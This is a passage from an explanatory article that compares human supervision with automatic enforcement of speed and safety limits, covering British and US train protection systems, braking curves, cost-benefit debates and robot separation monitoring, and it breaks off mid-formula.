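# Human supervisors and automatic enforcement of speed and safety limits in autonomous vehicles, robots and trains

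## What operational limits are and how they are kept

An operational limit is a bound that an automated vehicle, robot or train must not cross in use, such as a top speed, a minimum distance from people or the edge of a permitted area. To keep a machine within its limits, a person can watch it and step in, or a mechanism can slow or stop it automatically. Railways have combined these two methods for over a century, and cars that steer themselves now raise the same choice.

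A train running at 79 mph towards a curve with a 30 mph limit can be slowed by its driver or by an automatic device. These speeds come from Railway Age's *NTSB*, a trade magazine's account of a 2017 derailment near DuPont, Washington. The driver may remember the curve, or a trackside sign, a colleague in the cab or a horn may remind him. A device on the locomotive may apply the brakes whether or not he remembers. At 79 mph a train covers a mile in about 46 seconds, so the driver or the device has to act fairly soon.

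Limits differ in how long they apply. A fixed limit, like the one on the curve, stays the same for years, so a railway can record it once. A temporary limit lasts for days or hours. It is usually a temporary speed restriction, which protects a stretch of track or road while people repair it and ends when they finish. A conditional limit is permanent but applies only in certain circumstances, as in a school zone where the lower speed applies only while the lights flash.

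British track equipment illustrates all of these. RSSB's *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015), the country's rail standards body's guide for drivers and signallers, describes electronic speed traps between the rails. Traps before a permanent drop in speed are always on, while those before a signal are on only when it is red. For a temporary restriction, staff put down a portable magnet that sets off a warning in the cab, and sometimes they add a speed trap.

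A machine can keep only those limits that somebody has entered into it or that its sensors can detect. Fixed limits are easier to handle than temporary ones. At roadworks, temporary markings replace the usual ones, people hold up signs by hand, and some signs overrule others. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, regard such temporary changes as the major challenge for automated driving. Their claim is plausible, but it is the judgement of two engineers rather than a measurement, and one of them works for a company that provides remote driving, which the paper recommends for places like roadworks.

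An operational limit is also different from an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers design an automated driving system. A car can break a speed limit on a dry, clear day within its domain, and it can leave its domain without speeding if it runs into snow that its designers didn't plan for.

### Five steps and four arrangements

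To keep a machine within a limit, a person or an automatic system has to know the limit, measure what the machine is doing, detect a breach, decide on a response and act.

Two miles before the curve, the train is allowed to travel at 79 mph, so it doesn't break a limit until it is in the curve. *Train Protection Systems* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, defines "excessive speed" on the approach to a restriction as a speed that would prevent the train from complying when it enters. Detecting the breach therefore means predicting it, and the prediction depends on the train's weight, its brakes and the slope. A robot that must keep its distance from people needs room to stop for the same reason.

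The table shows who performs each step for a speed limit under four arrangements. The railway systems in the column headings are examples.

| Step | Sign | Warning (AWS) | Enforcement with override (TPWS) | Enforcement without override (PTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know the limit | Driver | Driver, after a horn | Machine, at fixed places | Machine, from a stored database |
| Measure the speed | Driver | Driver | Machine, at fixed places | Machine, continuously |
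| Detect the breach | Driver | Driver | Machine | Machine, in advance |
| Decide | Driver | Driver | Machine, unless a person has set it aside | Driver first, then machine |
| Act | Driver | Driver; machine brakes if he ignores the horn | Machine | Driver first, then machine |

A speed sign relies on the driver to notice it and slow down, and it is in the same place for every train. NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019), the US accident investigator's report on the accident at DuPont, explains that one large American railway puts its advance speed signs two miles before the restriction because freight trains need that much notice. A passenger train can brake much later, so its driver passes the sign well before he has to brake.

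A warning system alerts a person to a limit and leaves the response to that person. Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) is a warning system even though it can apply the brakes. It sounds a horn, and if the driver does not press a button within two or three seconds, the emergency brakes come on. AWS checks only that the button has been pressed, not how fast the train is going, so a driver who has pressed it can carry on at 79 mph. RSSB points out that the horn is also the same for red and yellow signals. Intelligent speed assistance, now found in many cars, can go a little further. It detects the speed limit, compares it with the car's speed, and then either warns the driver or limits engine power. In its warning form, it performs the first three steps and leaves the last two to the driver.

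Automatic enforcement slows, stops or holds back a machine at a limit without waiting for a person. An override is a person's action to suspend or disable that enforcement. Railways need overrides because a signal can fail at red, and trains then have to pass it. According to the Office of Rail and Road, British regulations let a driver override the protection if he has authority to pass a stop signal or to exceed a pre-programmed speed. On trains with the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), he presses a button that suspends the automatic stop at the signal for about 20 seconds, or about 60 on a slower freight train. The button does not affect the speed traps. To disable those, the driver has to use an isolation switch, which builders generally put out of reach of his seat. The signaller gives the permission, so a second person is involved in the decision, and the regulator wants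 the permission to state how far and for how long it applies.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) describes how the American system, positive train control (PTC), intervenes. PTC first warns the driver, which gives him a chance to slow the train himself. If he does not respond within a set margin, it makes a "penalty" application of the ordinary brakes, then applies the emergency brakes if that is not enough. The driver cannot cancel either application, and he can release the brakes only after the train has come to a full stop.

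The top row of the table does not show the work of the people who chose where to put the sign, laid the loops in the track, and typed the restriction into the database. People set the limit under all four arrangements, and they can set it incorrectly.

### The main train protection systems

Automatic train protection is the general name for systems that check a train's speed against the permitted speed and brake if it is too high. The British regulator keeps the name for systems that check throughout the journey. Four systems come up repeatedly in the accident record and the regulations:

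- AWS (Britain, since the 1950s) sounds a horn before caution and stop signals and some speed restrictions, and brakes if the driver does not acknowledge it.
- TPWS (Britain, from about 2000) brakes at certain places if a train passes a red signal, or approaches a red signal, a large drop in speed or the end of the line too fast.
- ETCS, the European Train Control System, continuously compares the train's speed with a safe speed that it works out from the distance to the next stop signal or restriction, and intervenes if the train is too fast.
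- PTC (United States) warns and then brakes to prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, entry into work zones and movements through wrongly set switches.

Systems that enforce speed differ mainly in whether they check it only at certain places or all the way. A TPWS speed trap checks speed at one place and consists of just two transmitters some distance apart. The first starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second before the time is up, the brakes come on. The timer on a passenger train runs for just under a second, so transmitters 20 metres apart will trigger the brakes on any passenger train doing more than about 46 mph. Freight trains brake differently, and their timer runs longer, which lowers the threshold by a fifth.

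Nothing checks the speed between traps. British law requires a trap before a speed restriction only where trains may approach at 60 mph or more and the restriction lowers the permitted speed by at least a third. The curve in the example, with a cut of 62 per cent, would qualify. A drop from 60 to 45 mph is too small to qualify, so the driver there relies on signs and memory unless the railway has fitted more than the law requires. The same law requires continuous protection wherever it is "reasonably practicable", which in British usage means wherever the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

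PTC is the continuous kind. According to *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, a page from the Federal Railroad Administration, the US rail regulator, it covered 57,536 route miles by the end of 2020, all that the law required. The regulator's *PTC System Information* lists permanent and temporary speed restrictions and work zones among what one version, Sentinel, enforces.

### Driving and supervising

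So far the person in the cab has been a driver, who applies the five steps to her own conduct. A supervisor has a different task, which is to watch an automated system, detect its errors and intervene.

A driver approaching the curve knows whether she intends to brake, but a supervisor of an automated system sees only that the vehicle is still doing 79 mph. The system may be about to brake, or it may have missed the limit. To tell which, she has to judge where braking should begin and wait until the vehicle has passed that point. The vehicle travels about 116 feet for each second she waits. If she brakes earlier, she is really driving, and the automation has saved her little work. An error that triggers no alarm is called a silent failure, and only her own watching will prompt her to act on one.

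SAE International, an engineering body, sets the standard vocabulary for cars in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels from 0 to 5. A supervised driving system is Level 2, meaning it steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver must watch and remains responsible. SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022) states that "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with your feet off the pedals. The driver must be ready to take over "with or without warning", according to *LEVELS OF AUTOMATION* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car industry's association.

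These definitions assign a person a role, whether or not the person performs it. SAE International states explicitly that a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. The definitions may therefore settle who should have been watching, but they cannot establish whether people do watch.

The levels also exclude warnings and momentary interventions such as automatic emergency braking, because these do not perform the driving task for a sustained period. Enforcement is therefore separate from automation. A mechanism can hold a car to a limit even when a person does all the driving, and a self-driving car can lack an independent mechanism for this.

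Most driverless vehicles are Level 4. Their automated features "will not require you to take over driving" (SAE International, 2022), but they work only under limited conditions. When such a vehicle meets something it cannot handle, it brings itself to a safe stop. During testing, and in some services, the company employs a safety driver, a supervisor who sits in the vehicle and can take control.

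Other people may be involved remotely, and their job titles are easy to confuse. As Hans and Walter define them, a remote monitor observes the vehicle but cannot drive it; a remote assistant helps in exceptional cases, such as by suggesting a route past an obstacle; and a remote driver steers and brakes over a video link. Waymo and Zoox, two American robotaxi companies, have chosen remote assistance. German law creates a "Technical Supervisor", who is responsible for the vehicle's compliance with traffic law without permanently monitoring it. Neither the Technical Supervisor nor a remote assistant is a supervisor in the full sense, because neither watches all the time. Even a good assistant may miss a speeding vehicle if it has misread the speed limit, because that error would not trigger a call for help.

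### Three positions

There are roughly three views on how to keep machines within their limits. One is to rely on an attentive person who knows she is responsible. Even the rules for automatic equipment leave some responsibility with a person. RSSB, for example, reminds drivers that TPWS does not relieve them of the duty to observe signals and speed restrictions.

Others want automatic enforcement to have final authority. Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, argued for this in Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB* (2019). His agency had investigated three fatal derailments of speeding passenger trains since 2013, and PTC could have prevented each of them. This is strong evidence that people can fail to slow a train down and that a machine could have caught the failure. It doesn't show how often people fail, because the argument includes no count of the curves that trains without PTC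 took safely.

The remaining camp would combine human supervision with automatic enforcement, and it can point to PTC as an existing example. Had PTC been working at DuPont, it would have alerted the engineer first and braked only if he did not slow down, as Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada describes PTC as an overlay on signals and human traffic controllers, which stay in place. Much of the disagreement is then about whether the person or the machine acts first, and whether the person may overrule the machine.

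The answer depends on whether supervisors notice that a limit is about to be passed and still have time to respond. It also depends on whether better signs, more training or a second person in the cab can make up for a missing mechanism, and on whether the mechanism has the right limit, since a brake will enforce a wrong database entry as strictly as a correct one.

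## The case for relying on an attentive, responsible person

Supporters of relying on trained people to keep to limits argue that they rarely fail, that they can cope when a limit is wrong, and that machines to enforce every limit cost far more than the harm they prevent. They also think a machine's operator should be responsible for what it does. Much of the evidence comes from Britain's railways, where researchers have counted both drivers' mistakes and their opportunities to make them.

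### How seldom trained drivers fail

When a train passes a stop signal without permission, British railways call it a signal passed at danger. Monk reports about 300 a year on the main lines in *Silent strain, visible risk*. Calculating an error rate from this also requires knowing how many red signals drivers came to.

Zhao, Stow and Harrison (2016), in *Estimating the frequency of trains approaching red signals*, criticise the common practice of dividing the number of signals passed at danger by miles travelled rather than by red signals approached. The choice affects which trains have the worst record. Empty passenger trains running to or from a depot have the highest rate per mile. They make up about 4 per cent of trains but account for 18 per cent of signals passed at danger over 20 years, according to RSSB's *Train operations*. They also meet more than four and a half times as many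 red signals per mile as trains with passengers on board. Freight trains have the highest rate per red signal, partly because their brakes are slower and weaker, according to RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger*.

The industry used to estimate the number of red signals that trains approach from small surveys of drivers. Zhao, Stow and Harrison, in *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data*, estimate it from the railway's live signalling data, which record when a train enters and leaves each section of track and when the signal at the end of it changes. The data don't include the train's speed, so it is hard to tell a train that stopped at a red signal from one whose signal cleared as it approached. They assumed that trains brake at a rate *a* of 3 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, so a train that enters a section at speed *V* needs *V/a* seconds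 to stop, or about 46 seconds at 30 mph. If the signal cleared sooner than that, they inferred that the train had not stopped. The method correctly classified all 118 signals in a log made from the cab.

They applied it to 74 million approaches over 244 days and found that about 5 per cent of trains stopped at a red signal. Their data covered 83 of the country's 160 signalling areas. If the other areas are similar, drivers meet roughly 11 million red signals a year and pass about one in 36,000 of them. This calculation is crude, but other estimates are fairly close. Madigan, Golightly and Madders, in *Application of Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to UK rail*, cite an earlier figure of 7.5 million red signals a year, which implies one failure in 25,000. A more recent comparison of national counts gives one in 43,000.

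According to the rail regulator ORR's page *Signals passed at danger*, most of these failures also happen in circumstances with little or no potential for harm, such as a small misjudgement of distance. Zhao and colleagues report that only 16 of the 293 failures in 2013/14 scored high enough on the industry's risk scale to count as potentially severe. On the estimates above, that is roughly one potentially severe failure for every 470,000 to 790,000 red signals.

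Few people do any task much more reliably than train drivers stop at red signals. Harrison, Stow and colleagues (2022), in *At the limit?*, compared drivers' performance at red signals with other train-driving tasks and concluded that it was approaching the accepted limits of human performance. So a machine that took over from the driver would replace judgement that already works very well.

Even a very low error rate, however, produces failures if there are enough opportunities. Suppose that drivers miss a speed restriction once in 100,000 approaches, a lower rate than any of the overall error rates above, and that 40,000 trains a year reach it, or about 110 a day. The railway should then expect one miss every two and a half years. But a driver who passes the restriction twice on each of 220 working days a year would expect to miss it once in about 227 years, so nearly every driver could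 truthfully say that he had never missed it.

| Assumed miss rate | Expected misses a year at 40,000 approaches | Average time between misses | Chance of at least one miss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25,000 | 1.6 | 7.5 months | 80% |
| 1 in 43,000 | 0.93 | 13 months | 61% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 33% |

The first two rows use rates for red signals, so they are only a rough guide to speed restrictions. The last column is calculated as if every approach were equally risky, but mistakes are more likely when drivers are tired or a signal is hard to see. A miss also doesn't always cause an accident, since a train that takes a gentle curve 10 mph too fast will probably stay on the track.

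Another problem with using the British rates as evidence for human attention is that the drivers had help from the AWS warning horn and, at many signals, from TPWS, which can brake the train. The regulator credits TPWS with greatly reducing serious incidents. The rates therefore describe attentive drivers with a warning system and some automatic enforcement, and do not measure how the same drivers would do with signs alone.

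RSSB takes the evidence of near-perfect driving as a reason for more enforcement. The fall in risk has levelled off over the last 10 to 15 years, and RSSB thinks further large reductions are unlikely without technology such as the European Train Control System. *Measuring Railway Signals Passed At Danger* (Nikandros and Tombs, 2007) had already described the same problem. Drivers' error rates were low and perhaps close to the human limit, but occasional catastrophes were still forcing the industry to consider expensive equipment. If drivers are that close to their limit, telling them to concentrate harder won't help much.

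### When the limit itself is wrong

Designers could not list in advance every case in which a limit should not apply, but a person can notice one when it arises. Suppose a car's map gives a motorway the 30 mph limit of the road beside it. A driver can see that braking to 30 in fast traffic would be dangerous, but an automatic system that follows the map will brake. Temporary speed signs sometimes stay up after repairs have finished, and signals can fail at red. On the railway, a signaller may have good reason to send a train past a working red signal, such as to rescue a broken-down train or to check whether the line ahead is clear.

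This argument is much stronger for limits that are too low than for limits that are too high. If the limit is 60 mph and the road is icy, a driver should slow to 30, and automatic enforcement allows this because it sets only a maximum. The driver's judgement and the mechanism conflict when he needs to exceed the stored limit, or when stopping is dangerous, as on a level crossing. These situations do occur, but they cover a much narrower range than all the cases in which a limit is wrong.

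People also make mistakes in these unusual situations. Madigan and colleagues examined 74 reports of minor incidents from seven British train companies, including 21 signals passed at danger. They planned to use a standard list of causes, but 18 contributing factors did not fit it because they involved departures from normal running. In one incident, a signalling fault meant hand signals had to be used to communicate with the signaller. In another, an unusual sequence of signals took a driver to a different platform than he expected. The researchers added a category for such conditions, which they thought could distract drivers.

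That is a reason to doubt that people are at their best when the rules no longer fit the situation. The sample can't show how often they go wrong, because it includes only incidents that the companies had already classified as involving human error. A driver who deals sensibly with a failed signal doesn't generate an incident report, so the data omit his success. The same gap weakens the argument for human judgement. Measuring the value of that judgement would require counting both the wrong limits that people corrected and the correct limits that they wrongly ignored.

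An override can meet part of the need. The person who uses it has to justify an exception instead of remembering to obey the limit every time.

### What it costs to enforce every limit

Automatic enforcement also uses money that could save lives in other ways. Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems* recounts that the official inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash recommended that British Rail, the state railway, fit Automatic Train Protection (ATP) to its network after two pilot schemes. ATP here means the particular system British Rail was developing.

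British Rail estimated in 1994 that a national system would cost about £759 million net over 20 years, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1996), the official record of Parliament. StrategicRISK, a magazine for risk managers, reports that British Rail expected the system to save about 50 lives, at roughly £14 million each. Britain was then spending about £700,000 on road safety for each life saved. Even at £2 million per life, a more generous figure for railways, saving 50 lives would have justified spending only £100 million.

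The Health and Safety Commission, an independent official body, advised that fitting ATP across the network was not reasonably practicable, and the government accepted this in March 1995. The transport secretary told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3 per cent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). The commission thought other safety measures would save more lives for the money. *The Economics of Automatic Train Protection in Britain* (1996) says that ATP would certainly save lives but finds that its costs far outweighed its benefits. The strongest form of the cost argument is also about safety, because more people die if the railway spends £14 million to save one person when the same money could have saved several.

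In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London after one of them passed a red signal, killing 31 people. StrategicRISK argues that ATP would have prevented the collision. The crash killed more than half as many people as British Rail had expected ATP to save in total, but it doesn't show that the calculation was wrong. At £2 million per life, 31 deaths come to £62 million, far below the cost of the system, and a single disaster is poor evidence of how often disasters happen. A better objection to the calculation is that it counts only deaths and leaves out injuries, wrecked trains, closed lines and the loss of public confidence.

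The calculation also covered only one expensive design, installed across the whole country. According to the same official advice, ATP might be justified on certain parts of the network (Hansard, 1997), and the commission estimated a cost of £11 million per life for full installation but £5 million for high-risk places only. Railway planners then chose TPWS, which checks speed only at selected places and was expected to remove about 70 per cent of the same preventable risk for much less money. British Rail's figures are therefore a good argument against installing the best available system everywhere, but a much weaker one against enforcement in the places where a mistake is most likely to kill people.

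Once the cheaper system was in place, a better one had less risk left to remove. After Ladbroke Grove, a public inquiry proposed a timetable for fitting more advanced protection. An industry report in 2002 estimated that an accelerated programme would cost £75 million per life saved. It also warned that the disruption could push passengers on to the roads, where more of them would die. A calculation that counts only train accidents would miss those deaths. An official economic review, HSE's *Train Protection*, considered the effects on rail capacity and other forms of transport, and also advised against the proposed timetable.

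The American figures for positive train control (PTC) were even less favourable. In its 2010 rule, the Federal Railroad Administration estimated 20-year costs of about $9.5 billion to $13.2 billion, depending on how it discounted future spending, and safety benefits of about $440 million to $674 million. PTC would have had to prevent roughly 20 times as much harm as the agency expected to pay for itself on safety alone. The agency issued the rule anyway because Congress had required PTC in 2008, weeks after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people.

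The main estimate of benefits left out business gains, such as fitting more trains on the same track and using less fuel, because they were too uncertain. These gains could narrow the gap between costs and benefits, but they would have to be very large to close it. The ratio also applies to the decision to build PTC, which the railroads have now done. Whether to keep it running depends on its future costs.

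Much of the expense in both countries came from fitting equipment to thousands of locomotives and signals. A car that already has a map of speed limits and computer-controlled brakes needs far less new hardware, so the railway cost figures don't directly apply to it.

### Who should answer for the machine

The remaining argument is that a person who is legally responsible for a machine should have the final say over what it does, and that a manufacturer should not lock her out. Rules that leave the duty with the driver of a train or car reflect a similar view.

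DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, acted on this view in January 2025. Its drones had used geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of restricted areas, such as the airspace around airports, unless the pilot unlocks them. In the United States, DJI replaced these blocks with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

DJI said the change returned control to operators, who bear the final responsibility for their flights. It pointed out that American regulators did not require manufacturers to install geofencing and now had other tools, including Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone in flight. The old blocks had also delayed people with permission to fly, such as emergency crews, who had to unlock the drone even after the aviation authority had approved the flight. This is probably DJI's best argument, because a company's map doesn't show who has permission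 to fly.

Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, objected that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was most worried about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. Geofencing had protected aircraft from these pilots as well as from experienced ones. An experienced pilot may well read a warning and act on it, but someone flying a drone for the first time may dismiss it without understanding it.

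Critics also noted that DJI announced the change a few days after a drone struck an aircraft fighting the wildfires in Los Angeles. Because the collision happened before DJI lifted its blocks, it can't be evidence of the change's effect. Measuring that effect would require counts of flights into the formerly blocked areas, and of flights nearby, before and after January 2025. Counts of drone sightings are a poor substitute, because a witness on the ground or in a cockpit can seldom identify the make of the drone, let alone know whether its pilot had dismissed a warning. DJI's decision therefore shows what one manufacturer thought about responsibility, but not whether warnings keep drones out of restricted airspace as well as blocks did.

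Responsibility can change what people choose to do, but it has much less effect on mistakes they don't know they are making. A train driver who fears punishment may put his phone away and still forget a signal, even though he has every reason to stop. When RSSB analysed signals passed at danger by empty trains, it found that 70 per cent of those with a known cause involved slips or lapses, most often because the driver was distracted or not paying attention.

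Blaming the operator can also hide a fault in the equipment or its layout. After a train passed a red signal at Purley, south of London, in 1989, the authorities prosecuted the driver. A court cleared him years later, when new evidence showed that trains had passed the same signal at red four times before. Madigan and colleagues studied companies' reports of minor incidents and found that the companies also concentrated on what the driver had done and rarely looked for causes in supervision or management.

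## The case for automatic enforcement

The argument for automatic enforcement starts from four premises. If people approach a limit often enough, someone will eventually fail to slow down. Some of these failures will kill people. A machine can detect sooner than a person that a vehicle is about to break a limit, and it can brake without waiting for anyone. If all four are true, there is good reason to let a machine override people wherever breaking a limit could be fatal.

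The NTSB investigates accidents but can't make rules, so it has spent half a century trying to persuade Congress and the rail regulator to require automatic enforcement. It has called for positive train control (PTC) since 1970, after two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, according to *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. In *Railroad Issue Areas*, a page from its list of most wanted safety improvements, the NTSB asked for "automatic control systems to override mistakes by human operators". PTC was on that list in some form almost every year from 2001 until the last railroads installed it in 2020.

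### Lapses, deaths and reaction times

The first premise can hold even if every driver is careful. If a driver has a chance *p* of missing a restriction on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* approaches is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000, this chance reaches 95 per cent after about 300,000 approaches. With 100 restrictions, each passed by 40,000 trains a year, trains make that many approaches in about four weeks.

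Lapses are close to certain for a whole railway or a large fleet over several years, but the premise is weak for one machine on one day. By the same formula, if 50 trains pass a temporary restriction over a weekend, the chance that any of them misses it is about 0.05 per cent.

The second premise is only that some lapses are fatal, so a few cases are enough to establish it. NTSB (2015) describes two. In the Chatsworth collision, which led Congress to require PTC, the engineer was texting when he passed a red signal. In December 2013, the engineer of a commuter train in the Bronx fell asleep and entered a 30 mph curve at 82 mph, and four people died.

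The NTSB told Congress in *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019) that it had investigated over 150 accidents since 1969 that PTC could have prevented, and that almost 300 people had died in them. That is about three accidents and six deaths a year. The count leaves out accidents that the agency did not investigate, and it isn't compared with the number of trips or miles that trains ran, so it can't show how likely a train was to have such an accident.

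It also does not resolve the objection about cost. Railroads spent roughly $15 billion developing and installing PTC, according to Fortune (2023). If the system prevents six deaths a year for 20 years, that is about $125 million per life saved, not counting injuries and damage.

The sleeping engineer also illustrates the other two premises. He could not detect the breach, so a sign or an instruction to pay attention could not have helped him. A horn might have woken him, but he would still have had to work out what was wrong and brake. A computer can check the train's speed several times a second whether or not the engineer is awake, and if it controls the brakes, it can slow the train without him having to understand a warning.

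Machine-safety engineers have a general rule that points the same way. ISO 12100, which *Towards safety4.0* describes as the basic safety standard for the design of machinery, tells designers to consider protective measures in a fixed order:

1. They try to remove the hazard through the design itself.
2. They protect people from any hazard that remains, with devices such as fences, sensors and automatic stops.
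3. They provide warnings and instructions about whatever risk is left.

The employer's procedures, training and supervision come after all of these. Under this order, a railway with a curve would first straighten the track if possible, then install enforcement, and only then rely on signs and training. In practice, railways can seldom afford to straighten the track.

This ranking reflects engineers' judgement from experience. It gives no failure rates, and it compares types of measure rather than particular devices. If a sensor stops a machine ten times an hour for no reason, workers may find a way to disable it, and it will then protect them less than a good procedure would. Even so, the ranking supports a presumption in favour of an automatic stop where one is available and affordable, and anyone who wants to rely on a person instead should have to explain why.

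### How a train enforces a speed limit

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is the best-documented example of continuous enforcement. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains how the ETCS onboard computer calculates when to brake.

The computer needs the train's position and speed, as well as the speed limit. Equipment beside the track sends the location and speed of each restriction, and details of the slopes ahead, through transponders, cable loops or radio. The computer also needs data about the train, mostly its brakes, which it receives before the journey starts.

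From these it calculates a braking curve, which is a prediction of how the train's speed will fall with distance once it brakes. In the simplest case the train slows at a constant rate *b*. If *v_t* is the target speed and *d* is the distance left before the restriction, the highest speed from which the train can still comply is

v(d) = √(v_t² + 2bd)

The formula comes from elementary mechanics. Braking at a constant rate *b* over a distance *d* reduces the square of the speed by 2*bd*.

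If the train approaching a 30 mph curve at 79 mph slows at 0.5 m/s², it needs about 1,070 metres and about 44 seconds to brake to 30 mph. The distance is (35.3² − 13.4²) ÷ (2 × 0.5), where 35.3 and 13.4 are the two speeds in metres per second. The permitted speed falls as follows:

| Distance before the curve | Highest speed that still allows compliance |
|---|---|
| 1,067 m | 79 mph |
| 750 m | 68 mph |
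| 500 m | 58 mph |
| 250 m | 46 mph |
| 0 m | 30 mph |

The train loses only 19 mph over the first half of this distance and 30 mph over the second half, so braking late makes it enter the curve much too fast. If braking begins five seconds late, the train enters the curve at about 42 mph, with almost twice the kinetic energy it should have. After a ten-second delay it enters at about 52 mph, and after a 20-second delay at about 67 mph.

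The brakes also need time to reach full force, and a driver needs time to respond to a warning. Suppose the railway allows two seconds for the brakes and eight for the driver. At 79 mph the train covers another 350 metres in those ten seconds, so the computer has to warn the driver about 1,420 metres before the curve. A driver who passes an advance sign two miles before the curve would get this warning about 50 seconds later. Unlike a fixed sign, the computer can time its warning to suit each train.

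Real trains don't slow at a constant rate. On a 1 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces braking by about 0.1 m/s², which lengthens the braking distance in the example from 1,070 to about 1,330 metres. The ETCS computer therefore joins several curves, one for each combination of slope and speed range, and has to do this for every restriction ahead. *An algorithm for braking curve calculations in ERTMS train protection systems* proposes merging slopes and targets into one table because calculating the square roots took so much computing power.

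Brakes vary too. The European Railway Agency distinguishes the deceleration a train normally achieves from the lower figure its operator can guarantee. One correction allows for differences between brake parts on dry rails. Another allows for wet rails, which the agency describes as still extremely difficult to model, so operators base that correction on field tests. The computer also allows for the possibility that the train is going faster than its instruments show and is still accelerating when the emergency brake is called for. These margins make the computer brake earlier than most trains need.

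Once it has the curve, the computer works backwards to a series of points at which it will prompt the driver or intervene:

- At the *indication* point, it prompts the driver to start braking.
- At the *permitted speed* point, a driver who is still going too fast has some extra time to brake before the computer does.
- At the *warning* point, it sounds an alarm.
- At the *service brake intervention* point, which is optional, it applies the ordinary brakes.
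- At the *emergency brake intervention* point, it applies the emergency brakes and bypasses the driver.

The agency calls the last of these a parachute, and says an older system that reacts only when a train passes a red signal is at best a parachute that opens too close to the ground. The comparison is fair, because such a system detects the error only after the train has used up the distance it needed to stop. The European Railway Agency's *ERA Braking curves tool handbook* (2024) lists the same points for the more recent version 4.0.0 of the specification.

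The design accepts part of the case for human drivers. It gives the driver two chances to slow the train more smoothly than the computer would, and the computer takes over only when waiting longer would make a breach unavoidable. The third premise is that a machine can detect a breach sooner. The machine can use that ability to work out how long it can safely wait, so the premise doesn't mean that it should act first.

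### What US law requires of PTC

PTC, like ETCS, warns the driver before it brakes, as Sumwalt (2018) told Congress. Under the Federal Railroad Administration's *Requirements for Positive Train Control systems* (2020), PTC must prevent derailments from excess speed. This covers permanent restrictions, limits over switches and "slow orders", the American name for temporary speed restrictions, so a database of permanent limits isn't enough. PTC must also keep trains out of work zones until the dispatcher or the worker in charge has given permission, so a person still decides when a train may enter.

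The rule covers main lines with regular passenger trains, and busy freight lines that carry any material poisonous to inhale. The regulator can exempt some quiet lines where trains carrying such materials are rare and travel at 40 mph or less. Railroads had until the end of 2018 to finish, or until the end of 2020 if they had installed the hardware by the first deadline and met some other conditions. Since then, nobody may start a new passenger service without working PTC. The NTSB reported that the train that derailed at DuPont in December 2017, before this ban took effect, was on its first run with paying passengers on that line.

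Even a PTC system that fully complies with the rule can allow some collisions. Sometimes a driver has to proceed at "restricted speed", slowly enough to stop short of anything he can see on the track. The rule treats PTC as preventing collisions in this situation as long as it enforces the upper limit of 15 or 20 mph. The driver must still judge whether he is going slowly enough for what he can see, so two trains can still collide at up to 20 mph.

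The rule also requires locomotives to record PTC's warnings, its brake applications and whether it was switched on. Each time PTC brakes correctly, the driver would probably have broken a limit without it. If a railroad also counted the restrictions its trains approached, it could use these records to calculate how often its drivers fail, which it can't do from accident counts.

The fourth premise, that a machine can act without a person, depends on predicting how far a train will travel after the brakes come on. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Development of an Adaptive Predictive Braking Enforcement Algorithm* (2009) explains that a wrong prediction can make a train overrun its target, stop too early or brake unnecessarily. The Federal Railroad Administration (2013) called early software for freight trains overly conservative and said it could interfere with normal running.

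Engineers design PTC's braking software so that 99.5 per cent of passenger trains stop before the target. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Passenger Braking Algorithm Enhancement* (2022) describes simulations in which the existing method achieved only 97.9 per cent, and another 21 per cent of trains stopped further short of the target than the researchers wanted. When the software accounted for the numbers of locomotives and cars, 99.7 per cent stopped in time, but the share that stopped too early rose to 38 per cent. Another change, which lets a slow train creep closer to its target, did much better on both measures, although the researchers tested it on different cases.

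A PTC overrun matters only when the driver has already failed to stop at the target. If drivers miss one target in 100,000 and PTC overruns in one of every 200 stops it has to make, both fail about once in 20 million approaches. If PTC instead stops the train in time in 97.9 per cent of cases, as in the simulation, both fail about once in 4.8 million. An overrun may be only a few metres long. These figures are for stopping at a target rather than slowing for a curve, and they assume that the two failures are independent. Slippery rails could cause both failures, and so could a driver who brakes later because he expects PTC to stop the train.

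### Keeping a robot away from people

Factory robots have an equivalent of the braking curve, but the limit is a distance that changes as people move. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the people near a robot, and the robot slows or stops before it can touch them. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set out the method. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the method and makes its distance formula binding.

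In the simplest version, described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an outer warning field and an inner protective field around a factory robot. The robot works at full speed while both are empty. As a person crosses the warning field, the robot slows in proportion to the person's remaining distance from the protective field, so it runs at half speed when the person is halfway across and stops when they reach the protective field.

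How large the protective field has to be depends on the protective separation distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula as

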